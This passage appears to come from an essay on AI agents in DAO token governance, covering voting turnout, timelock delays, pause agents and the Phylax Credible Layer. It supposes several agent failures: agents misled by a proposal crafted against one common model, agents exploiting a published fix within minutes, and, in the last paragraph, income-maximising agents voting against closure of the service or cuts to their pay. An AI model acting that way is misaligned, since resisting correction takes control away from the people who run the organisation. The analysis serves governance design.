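AI agents could make votes harder to steal. Feichtinger and colleagues found that on average only 5% of tokens were used in recent votes across the DAOs they examined. An agent could read every proposal for its owner, as Balietti and colleagues suggest, and check that the code matched the description. That check might have caught the hidden function in the Tornado Cash proposal. In the final minutes of Compound's 2024 vote, agents voting for inactive owners could have cast the roughly 49,000 extra votes needed to defeat the proposal.

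An attacker's agent could also wait until the last block to vote. Voting rules can deal with this without AI. The stablecoin projects Angle, Frax and Origin extend a vote by two days if it reaches the required turnout late. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

Agents would create a different risk if many owners relied on the same model. In 2021 a fault in Tally, a popular voting website, made some users vote for a proposal when they meant to vote against it, and nobody noticed for more than three months. The fault does not seem to have changed any result. A proposal deliberately worded to mislead one widely used model could win thousands of votes that owners did not intend. Balietti and colleagues also object that nobody may be able to explain an AI system's decision or be held accountable for it.

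Agents could make delays more useful to customers. In the earlier example of a hostile vote, 64% of customers had not withdrawn their money after two days. If nine in ten had agents that withdrew it immediately, that share would fall to about 6%. A much shorter delay could then protect customers and let repairs take effect sooner. But a lending service that has lent out much of its deposits could not repay everyone at once, so a false rumour might cause a run.

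Delays would work less well for repairs, because an agent might read the corrected code while it waits in a timelock and exploit the fault within minutes. This strengthens the case for pausing the affected function before publishing a repair.

An organisation could give an agent the power to pause. The agent would react faster than a council but would also make mistakes. Suppose a service handles 10,000 transactions a day, the agent wrongly flags one in a million as an attack, and a real attack happens every two years. In two years the agent would pause the service about seven times by mistake and once for a real attack. If each pause ended after an hour unless a person extended it, false alarms would close the service for less than four hours a year. But an attacker who learned how to trigger the agent could close the service repeatedly.

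Even an agent cannot pause a contract halfway through a transaction. Elem and Talmon describe a newer method, the Phylax Credible Layer, which checks transactions before they take effect. Designers set rules about what must never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming unsafe within a single transaction. The computer that orders the network's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, adopted the system in January 2026. The system can stop an attack at any speed, but only if somebody thought of the right rule beforehand, and customers have to trust whoever runs that computer.

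Agents with votes might also have a reason to oppose correction. Suppose the storage organisation had token voting and paid its suppliers partly in governance tokens. If the suppliers were agents told to maximise their income, they would gradually gain votes and oppose any proposal to close the service or cut their pay. If they held a tenth of the tokens and always voted, while everyone else had a turnout of 5%, they would win by more than two to one. People could still amend the organisation, but only if they more than doubled their turnout.
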